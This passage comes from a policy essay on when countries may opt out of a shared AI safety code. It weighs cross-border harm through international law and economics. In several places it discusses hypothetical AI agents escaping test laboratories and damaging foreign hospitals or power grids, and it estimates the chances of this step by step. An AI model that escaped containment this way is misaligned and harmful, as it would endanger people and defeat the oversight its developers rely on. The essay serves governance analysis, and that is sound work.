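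A better criterion is whether a country's own rule still protects its people after others have dropped theirs. Suppose a country bans face recognition in shops and its neighbour gets an exemption. A camera company moves to the neighbour, and the country with the ban loses 200 jobs, but its shoppers are still not scanned. If its government then lifts the ban to win back the jobs, that is its own decision, and the two countries are only competing for business.

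Containment of AI agents under test is different, because here the race counts as an externality. The strict country keeps its rule, but its laboratories fall behind those in the exempt country, and a growing share of the agents that could break into its hospitals come from there. The rule is as burdensome as before but protects fewer people, and the strict country can't restore that protection by keeping the rule.

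Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. Suppose that delays from containment lose a country 3, and that a country's uncontained laboratories cause expected damage of 2 at home and 2 in the only other country. If both countries contain their agents, each loses 3. If neither does, each loses 4. If one stops, it loses 2, while the other loses 5 and can reduce this to 4 only by stopping too. Each country therefore has a reason to drop containment, even though both lose less when both keep it.

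With face recognition, suppose that the rule also costs 3 and prevents damage of 4, all of it at home. Each country then loses 3 if it keeps the rule and 4 if it drops it, whatever the other does. Lost investment might raise the cost of keeping the rule, but a country that kept it would still get the protection. Erdélyi and Goldsmith describe the AI race as a competition for superiority that encourages people to cut corners on safety. By this criterion, cutting corners counts as an effect abroad when the danger crosses a border, but the competition itself does not.

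This is lenient towards countries that behave like tax havens. The political theorist Peter Dietsch argued in *Catching Capital* (2015) that states wrong one another when they design their taxes to lure away each other's tax base. He thinks a state's purpose matters as well as the effect. An AI exemption looks bad for the same reason if nobody at home wants it and it was written to attract foreign companies. The other members may refuse it as an abuse of the code, but they would be enforcing good faith among members, and a country could still argue that the commitment itself should be optional.

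In United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026), Tshilidzi Marwala compares AI developers to merchants who avoided a king's tax by docking a few miles down the coast, and warns that avoiding safety rules can become a competitive edge. When a company does move, the jobs and tax revenue that leave with it are lost business and don't count. But the home regulator may also lose the power to inspect a laboratory whose models can still reach hospitals at home. That loss counts because it increases a risk to people the regulator is supposed to protect.

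A country can have the same effect without an exemption. Lancieri and colleagues argue that technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator and so kept it from enforcing the EU's data protection law, which people in other member states also relied on. Ireland had not opted out of that law. Assessing an exemption, or a promise to comply, therefore requires looking at what companies will do as well as the text.

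### Information that crosses the border

Information spreads abroad easily and is hard to get back. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can copy them, and the company can't recall the copies. If the model could help somebody commit a serious crime, publishing its weights imposes a risk on people everywhere, and that risk counts as cross-border harm.

A chatbot's frank account of a massacre shouldn't count as harm when it reaches people in a neighbouring country, even if their government wants the massacre forgotten and calls the account a threat to its security. The only effect is that people learn something, and if that were harm, every censor could veto free speech in other countries. Thousands of automated accounts telling a neighbour's voters the wrong election date should count, because this interferes with how a people governs itself. Personal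 details of foreigners that leak from a model's training data are harder to classify, since countries disagree about how much privacy to protect.

Withholding a warning counts as cross-border harm in some cases but not in others. If an agent escapes from a country's own laboratory and the government keeps quiet, the silence counts because it prolongs a danger that began in that country. If the country's researchers find a flaw in software that somebody else wrote, keeping quiet is a failure to help and doesn't count. It may be shabby, and it may break a promise to share such findings, but it doesn't make anyone less safe than they already were.

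### Offence at how other people live

Suppose a country wants to opt out of a rule that restricts AI replicas of dead people, because many of its citizens would like to talk to a simulated parent. Most people in the neighbouring country think such replicas desecrate the dead, and they are genuinely distressed by a decision in which they have no say.

The economist Amartya Sen found a serious problem with counting such distress. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, began with small matters, such as whether you sleep on your back or your belly. He thought that society should leave these to you even if a nosey majority had strong views. He then showed that this minimal liberty can conflict with the *Pareto principle*, according to which one outcome is better than another if everybody prefers it. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, explains Sen's example,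 in which a prude and a lewd man have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* between them:

- The prude would most like nobody to read it. Failing that, he would rather read it himself than let the lewd man enjoy it.
- The lewd man would most like the prude to read it, because he enjoys the thought of the prude's shock. Failing that, he would rather read it himself than leave it unread.

It is the lewd man's own business whether he reads the book or nobody does. He wants to read it, so his reading it is better than nobody reading it. It is likewise the prude's business whether he reads it or nobody does. He would rather nobody did, so nobody reading it is better than the prude reading it. But both men would rather have the prude read it than the lewd man, so the prude reading it is better than the lewd man reading it. The ranking is therefore circular, with each outcome worse than one of the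 others, so no outcome is best.

The circle arises because each man cares more about what the other reads than about what he reads himself. Countries can also care more about each other's choices than about their own. If offence counts as an effect abroad, letting each country make some decisions for itself can conflict even with what all of them prefer.

Sen concluded that the Pareto principle sometimes has to give way. The philosopher Robert Nozick thought people's rights come first and society chooses among the options those rights leave open. Allan Gibbard, also a philosopher, suggested people may trade their rights, so the prude and the lewd man could sign a contract under which the prude reads the book. Sen objected that such a contract would be hard to enforce, since the lewd man can't be sure the prude will read it. Chang replies that this is a practical difficulty and doesn't make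 the trade undesirable.

Gibbard's solution suits international agreements, in which countries routinely trade away freedoms. The offended neighbours can offer the country something in return for banning replicas, and if it accepts, it has consented to the ban. They can't demand the ban without offering anything, just because they are offended.

Dworkin's distinction between personal and external preferences explains why. A personal preference is about what you get, and an external preference is about what other people get. In his example, a white applicant to a law school that excludes black students might support the policy because it improves his own chances, or because he has contempt for black people. Dworkin argued that only the personal preference should count. Counting external preferences too, which he called double counting, would make people's prospects depend on how much others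 respect them or like their way of life. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart replied that leaving out external preferences undercounts the people who hold them.

Chang thinks the phrase "double counting" assumes what Dworkin had to prove. He still excludes external preferences, partly because the right policy would otherwise depend on how many people hold illiberal views and how strongly. This worry is greater between countries than within one, because their populations are so unequal. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people. If offence counted, a mild dislike shared by a billion foreigners could outweigh anything Barbadians wanted for themselves.

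Offence therefore doesn't count, as Mill concluded about polygamy in Utah. The neighbours do have a personal preference about what their own children use, but they can act on it by keeping the replicas out of their shops.

The European Union likewise banned the import and sale of most seal products in 2009 because many Europeans thought the hunts cruel. Canada and Norway challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization. In 2014 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that the ban's main purpose was to address the public's moral concerns and that these could be a ground for restricting trade. It rejected Canada's argument that the EU should first have to show that seal hunts were crueller than the EU's own slaughterhouses and deer hunts. It held that members have some scope to define public morals by their own values, and that methods for assessing risk are little help in finding out what a public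 thinks is wrong.

The EU won only in part, because the Appellate Body found that it had applied its exception for Inuit and other indigenous hunters in a discriminatory way. The exception covered virtually all seal products from Greenland but few from Canada or Norway. In *Sealing the Deal* (2014), a commentary for the American Society of International Law, Rob Howse, Joanna Langille and Katie Sykes saw the rule against discriminatory application as a safeguard against governments that use moral concern as a cover for protectionism.

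The ruling doesn't show that offence counts, because the EU closed its own market without claiming a right to stop Canadians from selling sealskin elsewhere. The Appellate Body also left open whether the exception for public morals has territorial limits. By analogy, a country could keep AI replicas off its own market on moral grounds, but the ruling doesn't support refusing its neighbour an exemption. Closing a market as large as Europe's comes closer to stopping the practice abroad, since a hunter who loses his European customers may have to give up hunting.

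### Who is harming whom

The discussion so far assumes that the country that wants the exemption is the one doing the harm. The economist Ronald Coase questioned this kind of assumption in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). In one of his examples, a confectioner's machinery disturbed the doctor next door. The machinery harmed the doctor, but stopping it would have harmed the confectioner, so Coase called the problem reciprocal. Somebody has to decide which of the two may harm the other, and the aim is to avoid the more serious harm.

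A strict common rule on AI can also harm people abroad. Suppose that a model for designing medicines could also design poisons, and that the code keeps it off the market for two years of tests. If a country gets an exemption, its neighbours risk being poisoned. If the neighbours refuse the exemption, patients wait two years for medicines and some of them die, including patients in third countries. The assessment should include those deaths. It should also consider the American argument that fast development at home protects everyone, provided that somebody can describe how the protection would reach people abroad.

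Coase also showed that a right can matter less than it seems when the parties can bargain. Suppose that an exemption is worth 10 to a country and costs its neighbours 6 in extra precautions. If the neighbours have the right to refuse, the country can pay them 7 to agree, and both sides gain. If the country has the right to go ahead, the neighbours would have to offer at least 10 to stop it, more than the 6 they would save. The exemption goes ahead in both cases, and the right determines only who pays for the precautions. But this depends on bargaining being easy and on money being able to make up for the losses. Neither condition holds when dozens of governments are negotiating over a possible mass poisoning, so whoever has the right largely decides what happens.

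The philosopher Joseph Raz held more generally that judgements about harm depend on earlier judgements about people's rights, as Tahzib explains in *What is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle*. The translator and the hospital patient both end up worse off. If only the patient has a complaint under the test, that is because patients have a right that nobody wreck their hospital, while translators have no right to their customers. If every people had a right to whatever technology it could build, the neighbours who blocked the medicine model would be the ones doing harm. But hardly anybody could build anything if every people instead had a right to complete safety from foreign technology.

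The countries that share a code therefore need to agree on a baseline of rights before they argue about harm. A modest baseline would protect life, health, property, essential services and the institutions of self-government. It would give nobody a right to customers, to a place in the AI race or to other people's approval. Most governments already claim at least these protections for themselves, so they can hardly deny them to others. The baseline doesn't settle the case of the medicine model, because health is at stake on both sides and somebody has to compare the two claims.

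### A checklist, and two ways to get it wrong

For each effect abroad that somebody complains of:

1. Describe the steps from the exemption to the person affected. If nobody can, leave the effect out.
2. Name what that person stands to lose. Leave out lost customers and disapproval of how others live.
3. If the complaint is about competitive pressure, check whether the complaining country's own rule would still protect its people. If it would, this is rivalry.
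4. Check whether the people affected had a say or have accepted compensation. If so, it isn't an externality.
5. Do the same for people abroad who would lose if the exemption were refused.

A common mistake is to count so many effects abroad that no commitment stays optional. Usually a single category of effect is responsible. If lost business counts, for example, even an exemption for police cameras fails, because some foreign company will sell less of a product that complies with the common rule. Governments tend to make this mistake when their own industries complain. A simple check is to try to think of an exemption that would pass. If nobody can, the rule for deciding which effects count is too loose.

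The opposite error is to count only proven injury and exclude every risk, a standard that sounds rigorous and suits companies that want to release a model quickly. When a country asks to leave a containment rule, the exemption hasn't injured anybody yet, and only the accident the objectors want to prevent could prove them right. Governments should ask for evidence in the next step, when they judge how likely the accident is. A risk with little evidence behind it may well fail that step.

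## Step two: judge how much harm, and how likely, is too much

Most effects that count as cross-border harm are still too small or too unlikely to justify refusing a country an exemption. An untested AI scheduling agent might garble a foreign hospital's letters or shut down its intensive care unit. Both would harm people abroad, but hardly anyone would make testing compulsory because of the letters. Countries that share a code therefore need a threshold that accounts for how bad the harm would be and how likely it is.

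To set such a threshold, international lawyers ask whether a country has taken enough care, while economists ask whether a common rule's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. The two tests often lead to the same decision, but an exemption can benefit the world as a whole and still wrong the people it endangers.

### The no-harm rule

In the 1920s and 1930s, a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, sent sulphur fumes down the Columbia valley into Washington State, where they damaged crops and trees. The United States and Canada took the dispute to a tribunal. The tribunal held in its final *Trail Smelter* award in 1941 that no state has the right to let fumes from its territory injure people or property in another. This rule applied only if the case was "of serious consequence" and there was "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury.

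This award gave rise to the *no-harm rule*, a country's duty under international law to take due care that activities on its territory do not cause significant harm abroad. The duty also covers harms other than pollution. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and 44 people died. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, held in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949 that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships.

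Nearly every AI exemption would pass the *Trail Smelter* standard, because it hasn't injured anyone yet. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) cover risks as well as injuries. (The Commission is a group of lawyers who draft rules for the UN.) A risk qualifies if significant harm is very likely, or if disastrous harm is possible but unlikely.

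Suppose an exemption lets companies sell untested billing agents, and several foreign clinics will probably lose patient records every year as a result. The harm is limited but very likely, so the risk qualifies. A one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of an engineered epidemic also qualifies, because the harm would be disastrous. A one-in-a-thousand chance that a single clinic loses some records does not qualify, because the harm is both limited and unlikely.

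The Commission counts harm as "significant" if it has a real and measurable effect on something like health, industry or property. Such harm must be more than detectable but needn't be serious. The externality test has a higher threshold, because it covers only serious harm. An exemption could therefore pass the test while the country still owed its neighbours care under the no-harm rule. That seems right, since a country that opts out of a common testing rule should still supervise its own laboratories.

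The Commission judged risk by what a properly informed observer would have seen. A government can't escape the duty by not looking for risks, and it has to keep checking which activities on its territory are dangerous. But it isn't responsible for consequences that nobody could have foreseen.

The standard of care is *due diligence*. A state must take all appropriate measures to prevent the harm, or at least to minimise the risk, but it doesn't have to guarantee success. The more dangerous the activity, the more care it must take. It must require prior authorisation for hazardous activities, based on an assessment of the harm they could do abroad. Neighbours can help to plan the precautions, but they can't veto the activity. The externality test gives the other members of a code something like a veto, because they can refuse an exemption. But they are holding a country to a rule it has agreed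 to, while the Commission's articles were meant for countries with no such agreement.

The articles have two weaknesses as law for AI. Governments had concluded no treaty based on them by July 2015, according to the United Nations' *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*. They also cover only harm that arises from an activity's "physical consequences". In the Commission's example of a weapons depot, they cover the risk that the explosives will blow up, but not the risk that somebody will use the weapons in a war.

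An AI agent that escapes from a laboratory and damages a foreign power grid is a little like the explosion. A gang using a published model to attack the grid is more like the war, so the articles might not cover misuse, which is one of the main reasons for AI safeguards. A government could even argue that the articles cover neither case because software has no physical quality. Governments also disagree about whether the wider no-harm rule applies to computer networks. New Zealand said in 2020 that it was not yet convinced, while Germany accepted in 2021 that the rule does apply.

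The externality test doesn't need the physical limit. The Commission adopted that limit to keep the subject manageable, mainly by excluding harm from monetary and social policy. Step one already excludes most of that harm because it counts as lost business.

### Care in proportion to the danger

The fullest recent account of the duty is in the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), in which the Court answered the General Assembly's questions about climate change. The Court held that the duty applies even when many countries cause the harm together and nobody can work out each one's share. It rejected some governments' argument that the duty covers only direct harm from one country to another.

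Like the Commission, the Court combined the probability of harm with its severity, and held that states must take more care as either increases. It called the standard for climate change "stringent". It expected states to use readily available technology that reduces a risk, and to seek out the scientific information they need. A state that ignores "plausible indications" of a risk has not been diligent, even if the science is unsettled.

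The Court also said that states must consider the combined effect of their activities, which matters for exemptions. Suppose the members of a code refuse any exemption that adds more than 0.1% a year to the chance of a disaster, and ten countries each ask for one that adds 0.05%. Every request passes, but together they add about 0.5%. The members should therefore judge each new exemption together with the ones they have already allowed.

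The analogy with AI is imperfect. The Court's advisory opinion isn't binding, and it is about the environment. The Court could also rely on reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which it treated as the best available science. It called the risk to the climate "indisputably established", whereas the most extreme risks from AI are still disputed.

### Does the law already require AI safeguards?

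Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. If they are right, no opt-out could free a country from doing something about that risk. Their argument has five steps:

1. Many experts think that AI could cause human extinction, though nobody knows how likely this is.
2. Under the *precautionary principle*, scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.
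3. This principle applies outside environmental law, and it obliges states to act instead of merely allowing them to.
4. Under human rights law, states must protect life from foreseeable threats, including those from private companies and those to people abroad. This duty includes precaution.
5. So states must regulate AI.

The weakest step is the claim that precaution is a duty outside environmental law. The three lawyers have good evidence that it is a duty for the environment, such as a 2011 opinion on seabed mining by the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. They also have good evidence that it applies outside the environment, such as the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety. But that agreement only allows a country to restrict a product provisionally when the evidence is insufficient, and doesn't require it to. The lawyers need a source that establishes a duty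 outside environmental law. The closest are rulings by the European Union's courts that have required authorities to act on uncertain risks to health and safety, but EU law binds only EU members.

The paper cites opposing authorities in its footnotes. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst wrote in 2007 that, in general international law, the principle applied only to the environment. In a 1998 dispute over hormones in beef, the WTO's Appellate Body said the principle had yet to receive "authoritative formulation", at least outside environmental law.

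Human rights law fills part of the gap. In 2019 the UN's Human Rights Committee said that states must exercise due diligence against reasonably foreseeable threats to life, even if nobody dies. However, it endorsed precaution specifically for environmental damage, climate change and unsustainable development. The European Court of Human Rights has applied the right to life to dangerous activities such as rubbish tips and reservoirs. In one of these cases, methane exploded at an Istanbul rubbish tip and killed 39 people, two years after experts had warned the authorities of the danger. It was already well known that methane explodes, but scientists still disagree about whether AI could cause extinction.

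A narrower version of the argument is more convincing. In 2025, AI companies couldn't rule out that their models would help novices develop biological weapons, so a government can hardly call that threat unforeseeable. It probably has a duty to investigate and to supervise the companies.

But this duty doesn't specify which safeguards a country must adopt, and Druzin and colleagues deliberately leave that open. A country could license its own laboratories strictly and still ask for an exemption from the common tests. The other members would then have to judge whether its licensing protects foreigners as effectively as the tests would.

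### What a common rule has to be worth

Economists usually start with the drawback of giving people with different preferences the same rule. Wallace Oates stated the classic result, the *decentralization theorem*, in *Fiscal Federalism* (1972). Suppose a public good affects only the people of the jurisdiction that provides it, and providing it centrally saves no money. Then letting each jurisdiction have the amount that suits it best is at least as good as any uniform amount, and usually better.

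Suppose two countries rate rules on police cameras from 0 to 10 for strictness. One wants a 2 and the other an 8, and a country's loss is the square of the distance between the rule it wants and the rule it gets. If each chooses for itself, neither loses anything. The best common rule is a 5, which gives each country a loss of 9, or 18 in total. If the cameras have no effect across the border, the common rule has no benefit to offset that loss.

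The result changes if there are effects abroad. Suppose the rule is about containing AI agents, and the laxer country's preferred rule does damage of 30 to its neighbour, while a rule of 5 would do none. A common rule of 5 costs 18 but prevents damage of 30, so it is worth having. A *minimum* of 5 is better still, because the stricter country can keep its 8 and the total cost falls to 9. Most proposed AI safeguards are minimums, since a code that requires tests rarely stops a country from requiring more of them. Sharing them therefore has a lower total cost than sharing a rule that has to be identical everywhere.

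Casella and Frey (1992), in *Federalism and clubs*, reach much the same conclusion as Lord did about opt-outs in Europe. People have to decide on a *non-excludable good*, which nobody can be shut out of, for the whole area it covers, but smaller groups with similar preferences can provide other goods. A country would then belong to many overlapping groups. It might share containment rules with the whole world but set its own camera rules.

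Economists have often dismissed such a system as too hard to run. Casella and Frey reply with the example of Thurgau, a Swiss canton of about 250,000 people, which had 442 special-purpose bodies in 1987 for services such as water, fire brigades and homes for the elderly. Thurgau shows that people can manage many memberships at once, though supplying water is easier than verifying what happens inside an AI laboratory.

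Alberto Alesina, Ignazio Angeloni and Federico Etro put effects abroad and differing preferences into one model in *International Unions* (2005). In essence, the welfare of country *i* is:

*Uᵢ = y − gᵢ + aᵢ H(gᵢ + βG)*

Here *y* is the country's income, *gᵢ* is what it spends on a public good such as safety, and *G* is what all the other countries spend on it. *aᵢ* measures how much the country values the good, and *H* is a function that rises more and more slowly. The spillover, *β*, is 0 if other countries' spending doesn't benefit this country and 1 if it benefits this country as much as its own spending does.

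Suppose two countries are identical and *H* is the natural logarithm. If each acts alone, it spends until one more dollar brings its own people only a dollar's worth of benefit, which happens at *a*/(1 + *β*). If they decide together, they also count the benefit to each other, and each spends *a*. The two amounts are the same when there is no spillover, so the countries have no reason to decide together, but with a full spillover each country acting alone spends only half of what they would choose together.

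When countries differ, a union that sets one level by majority vote gives some members more safety than they want and others less. Alesina and his co-authors conclude that a union has to choose between having many members and having many common policies. They also find that majorities tend to centralise too much, and that a constitution can correct this by limiting the union to certain policies. The externality test could provide such a limit for AI by making only commitments with serious effects abroad compulsory.

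### An invented safeguard

These theories add up gains and losses without giving special weight to people who had no say. An example with invented numbers shows when this matters.

A country gains $2 billion a year by dropping a safeguard. Without the safeguard, there is a 0.1% chance each year of an accident that would cost $10 trillion, a little under a tenth of the world's annual output. Ninety percent of the loss would fall abroad.

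The expected loss is the chance of the accident multiplied by its cost, or $10 billion a year. The country opts out because it gains $2 billion and bears only $1 billion of this loss. Everyone together, including the country, loses a net $8 billion a year.

If only 5% of the loss fell abroad, the country would face an expected loss of $9.5 billion, so it would keep the safeguard even without a common rule. If 90% fell abroad but the chance of an accident were only 0.01%, the total expected loss would be $1 billion. Opting out would then produce a net gain across all countries, but foreigners would still bear $0.9 billion of expected loss with no compensation.

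| Yearly chance of accident | Share of loss abroad | Expected loss at home | Expected loss abroad | Does a $2bn gain make opting out pay for the country? | Does it pay for everyone together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | $1bn | $9bn | Yes | No |
| 0.1% | 5% | $9.5bn | $0.5bn | No | No |
| 0.01% | 90% | $0.1bn | $0.9bn | Yes | Yes |

If 90% of the loss would fall abroad, the country will want to opt out whenever the yearly chance of the loss is below 0.2%. Counting the losses in all countries, opting out is worthwhile only if the chance is below 0.02%. The country tolerates ten times too much risk because it bears a tenth of the loss. A very small country that would bear only 0.1% of the loss, but could attract the same $2 billion of business, would tolerate a yearly chance of up to 20%.

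The economic and legal approaches give different results for the table's last row. An *efficiency test* would allow any exemption whose total gains exceed its total losses, and this one passes. The externality test is based on what the exemption does to people outside the country. They face a small chance of losing $9 trillion and get nothing in return. The International Law Commission meant to include unlikely disasters of this kind.

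The best defence of the efficiency test, that every country would gain from it in the long run, holds only if countries take turns imposing small risks on the others and profiting from them. If the United States and China have most of the frontier laboratories, they will collect most of the gains every year, while a country like Barbados will bear a share of the risk every year, much like a minority that loses every vote.

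Some governments raised a similar problem with the Commission's drafts. They wondered whether requiring countries to negotiate an equitable balance of interests, as the drafts did, weakened the duty of due diligence. According to a United Nations record of the debate, the Commission's special rapporteur thought that it only defined the duty in a way both sides could accept. On this view, a $2 billion gain could affect which precautions a country has to take, but it couldn't excuse the country from taking any. If a different safeguard would remove most of the risk for $100 million a year, the country should adopt it. If there is no such safeguard and the country won't compensate anybody, the other countries have good reason to refuse the exemption, even though the world would be $1 billion a year richer with it.

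### The same facts and different attitudes to risk

If we multiply the probability of a loss by its size, a 0.1% risk of losing $10 trillion counts the same as a certain loss of $10 billion. Many people would much prefer the certain loss. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), a study of economic growth and existential risk, the economist Charles Jones showed how much such aversion to risk can matter.

In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of human extinction. These numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. Society has to choose how many years to use AI before stopping for good. Using it for longer makes people richer if they survive, but raises the chance of extinction.

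If one more year of AI adds 10% to consumption and carries a 1% chance of losing everything, the decision to continue depends on *v*, the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Society should continue while 1% of *v* is less than 10%, and stop when *v* reaches 10. Jones puts *v* at about 6 for the United States today. *v* rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money.

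The speed of that rise depends on *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If *γ* is 1, doubling your consumption adds the same amount to your wellbeing however rich you are. If it is 2 or 3, people soon have almost all the benefit that consumption can bring. If *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's level, then with *γ* = 1, *v* is 6 + ln *c* and reaches 10 when *c* is about 55. With *γ* = 2, *v* is 7*c* − 1 and reaches 10 when *c* is only about 1.57.

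| *γ* | Years of AI use before stopping | Consumption when AI use stops | Total chance of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

Two governments could therefore agree about how fast AI would make them richer and how dangerous it is, and still disagree about whether to accept a 4% or a 33% chance of extinction. More research on AI wouldn't settle that disagreement. Jones also found that people should accept much more risk if AI helps them live longer, because they are then risking lives to extend lives rather than to get richer.

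Income also affects how much risk a country would accept. If *γ* is 2 everywhere, Jones's formula implies that a year of life in a country with half of American consumption is worth 2.5 years of consumption, compared with 6 in the United States. That country would want to use AI for 11 years and accept an 11% chance of extinction. Its government would have the same preferences as the American one but more to gain from growth, so accepting more risk wouldn't make it more reckless.

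Differences like these in attitude to risk are a good reason to let each people take risks with its own future, but they can't justify an opt-out that endangers foreigners who gain nothing from it. Everyone in Jones's model shares the gains as well as the danger. For foreigners who share only the danger, we can set growth to zero in the formula, and the acceptable number of years is then also zero, whatever the value of *γ*.

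### Settling a tenfold disagreement

In the invented example, if the country puts the yearly chance of an accident at 0.01% and its neighbours put it at 0.1%, they will disagree even about whether the exemption does more good than harm for the world as a whole. Real disagreements about AI can be much larger than this tenfold gap. In a 2022 survey that Druzin and colleagues cite, over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and many others did not.

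A few years' experience won't settle whether the chance of an accident is 0.1% or 0.01% a year. The probability of a decade without one is 99% at the higher rate and 99.9% at the lower, so a clean record is hardly a reason to believe the lower number.

If both estimates are equally likely to be right, the chance to use is their average, 0.055%, so the expected loss is $5.5 billion and the exemption fails. The average is close to the higher estimate because most of the expected loss comes from the possibility that the pessimists are right. But if governments know that the others will average their estimates, those that oppose an exemption can exaggerate theirs until it fails.

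Dividing the estimate into steps is better because it shows where countries disagree. Suppose the country thinks there is a 10% chance each year that an agent escapes, a 10% chance that an escaped agent reaches a critical system, and a 1% chance that it then causes a disaster. Multiplied together, these give a 0.01% chance of disaster each year. The neighbours may accept the first two figures but put the last at 10%, which raises the total to 0.1%. The disagreement is then about what an agent can do once it is inside a power grid or a hospital network. Engineers can investigate that on a copy of the network, without waiting for a disaster.

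Neither side should have the final word on the estimate, since each would be judging its own case. The International Court of Justice said that whether a risk of significant harm exists "should be determined objectively". For the climate, the Court could use the work of an established scientific panel. The UN's scientific panel on AI could do similar work, but it is new, and its members would have to judge events that have never happened. It might be most useful if it published a range of estimates for each step, with reasons, instead of a single probability for the end of the world.

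The members of the code also need to agree in advance what to do when the range includes both acceptable and unacceptable values. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticizes the precautionary principle because he thinks it can forbid every option, including doing nothing. But in *Laws of Fear* (2005) he made an exception for potential catastrophes to which nobody can assign probabilities. For these, his *Anti-Catastrophe Principle* supports a large margin of safety, achieved at the lowest possible cost. This suits the worst AI risks better than a precise calculation with unreliable numbers. It helps less when both choices could be catastrophic, for example if an exemption would release a model that might cause one epidemic or cure another.

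### Who has to prove it

When the evidence doesn't settle whether an exemption is safe, the result depends on who has the burden of proof. The country gets the exemption if its neighbours must prove it dangerous, but they can refuse it if the country must prove it safe.

In international law, the state that complains usually has to prove its case. In a dispute with Uruguay over pulp mills on a river they share, Argentina argued that Uruguay should instead have to show that the mills were safe. The International Court of Justice held in 2010 that precaution might help to interpret the two countries' treaty but did not reverse the burden of proof.

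Waiting to regulate AI until governments know more about its existential risk would be sensible if that knowledge were sure to come before an accident, but it may not. John McGinnis, a law professor who opposes such regulation now, argues for waiting because AI's benefits are certain while the danger is speculative. Vanuatu's ambassador, Robert van Lierop, replied "The proof, we fear, will kill us" when small island states were given the same advice in the 1991 climate negotiations.

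Druzin and colleagues would put the burden on AI developers to understand a product's dangers before selling it. They admit that this reading of the precautionary principle doesn't yet have enough international support. Their strongest point is that the party running a dangerous activity usually has most of the information about it, and neighbouring countries can't test a model they have never seen.

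They also mention a precedent close to an opt-out. A 1992 treaty on the North-East Atlantic banned the dumping of radioactive waste but let Britain and France keep the option of resuming it after a number of years. To keep that option, they had to report scientific studies showing that dumping wouldn't endanger people or sea life. Both gave up the option in 1998.

For exemptions from an AI code, the burden of proof could shift partway through. The members that object would first have to give some evidence for each step of the route to harm they described in step one, though they wouldn't have to show that the harm is probable. The country seeking the exemption would then have to show that its own arrangements keep the risk about as low as the common rule would. This is compatible with the pulp mills judgment because the country is asking to be released from a promise, not defending a freedom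 it already has, and the others may reasonably ask for evidence before they agree.

A country that never made the promise has a stronger case for leaving the burden of proof on the others. Even so, the climate opinion that the United Nations circulated is strict with states outside the climate treaties. Such a state can meet its duties by cooperating in an equivalent way, but if it doesn't, it has "the full burden" of showing that its policies comply. The Court could say this because the danger was well established and nearly every state had joined at least one of the treaties. If 20 countries agreed on an AI code, they could expect other countries to prove compliance with it only as more countries joined and the evidence of danger grew.

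The burden also shouldn't be so heavy that only rich countries can meet it. A $50 million safety study is a small expense for a frontier company but could be impossible for a government with a handful of AI specialists. The Court accepted that a state may not be at fault for failing to act on scientific information it lacks the means to obtain or use, but said that limited means never justify a general exemption from care. If a poor country asks for an exemption, the other members could lend it evaluators and judge the request on what they find.

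## Step three: ask whether the opt-out would last

An exemption that passes the first two steps today may fail them in five years, for example if a frontier laboratory moves to the exempt country to escape a testing rule. Before the members of a code grant an exemption, they need some idea of whether it will continue to pass.

A leading theory of opt-outs in the European Union predicts that high interdependence will often produce them. A more popular view is that high interdependence makes opt-outs untenable, although "untenable" can mean several things. If that view is right, AI opt-outs are little cause for concern, because models and accidents cross borders so easily that every country will eventually have to join.

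### Three meanings of "untenable"

An opt-out may be:

- *costly*, if it hurts the country that takes it;
- *harmful*, if it hurts the countries that keep the commitment;
- *unstable*, if it soon ends, because the country joins after all or the other members abandon the commitment.

Under the externality test, the other members have a reason to refuse an opt-out only if it harms other countries. A people may choose an opt-out that leaves it worse off, just as Mill's drinker may ruin his own health. An unstable opt-out may waste the negotiators' time, but there is little reason to forbid it if it harms no other country while it lasts.

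Denmark's opt-out from the euro puts the country at some disadvantage. Denmark ties the krone to the euro, so its central bank has to follow the European Central Bank's interest rates closely without a vote on them. But the opt-out does hardly any damage abroad, and it has lasted since the euro began in 1999. A tax haven, by contrast, harms its neighbours and profits from doing so, and it can carry on for decades because it has no reason to stop.

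Interdependence only pressures a country to join if staying out hurts that country, and many opt-outs that harm other countries are profitable for the country that opts out. We therefore can't rely on interdependence to end the opt-outs that the externality test forbids.

The closest thing to the popular claim in the academic literature comes from the political scientist Frank Schimmelfennig. In a chapter of *Overcoming Crisis in the European Union* on the limits of opt-outs, he argues that large externalities between the countries inside an arrangement and those outside make opt-outs "unlikely or short-lived". If the members' cooperation hurts outsiders, the outsiders will want to join. A country outside a common market, for example, may lose foreign investment to the countries inside. If the cooperation benefits outsiders, as an ambitious climate policy would, they can enjoy the benefits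 without contributing, and the members may start to wonder why they should contribute either.

In the climate case, the members' cooperation breaks down while the outsider stays out. Schimmelfennig's example of asylum policy shows how the same problem can stop cooperation from starting. After more than a million people sought asylum in Europe in 2015, some governments considered a closer arrangement among willing countries to share the work, but they never set it up. A better asylum system might have attracted more people to those countries, while the countries that stayed out would have had fewer to look after.

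His argument is about externalities, though, not about interdependence in general.

### When interdependence leads to opt-outs

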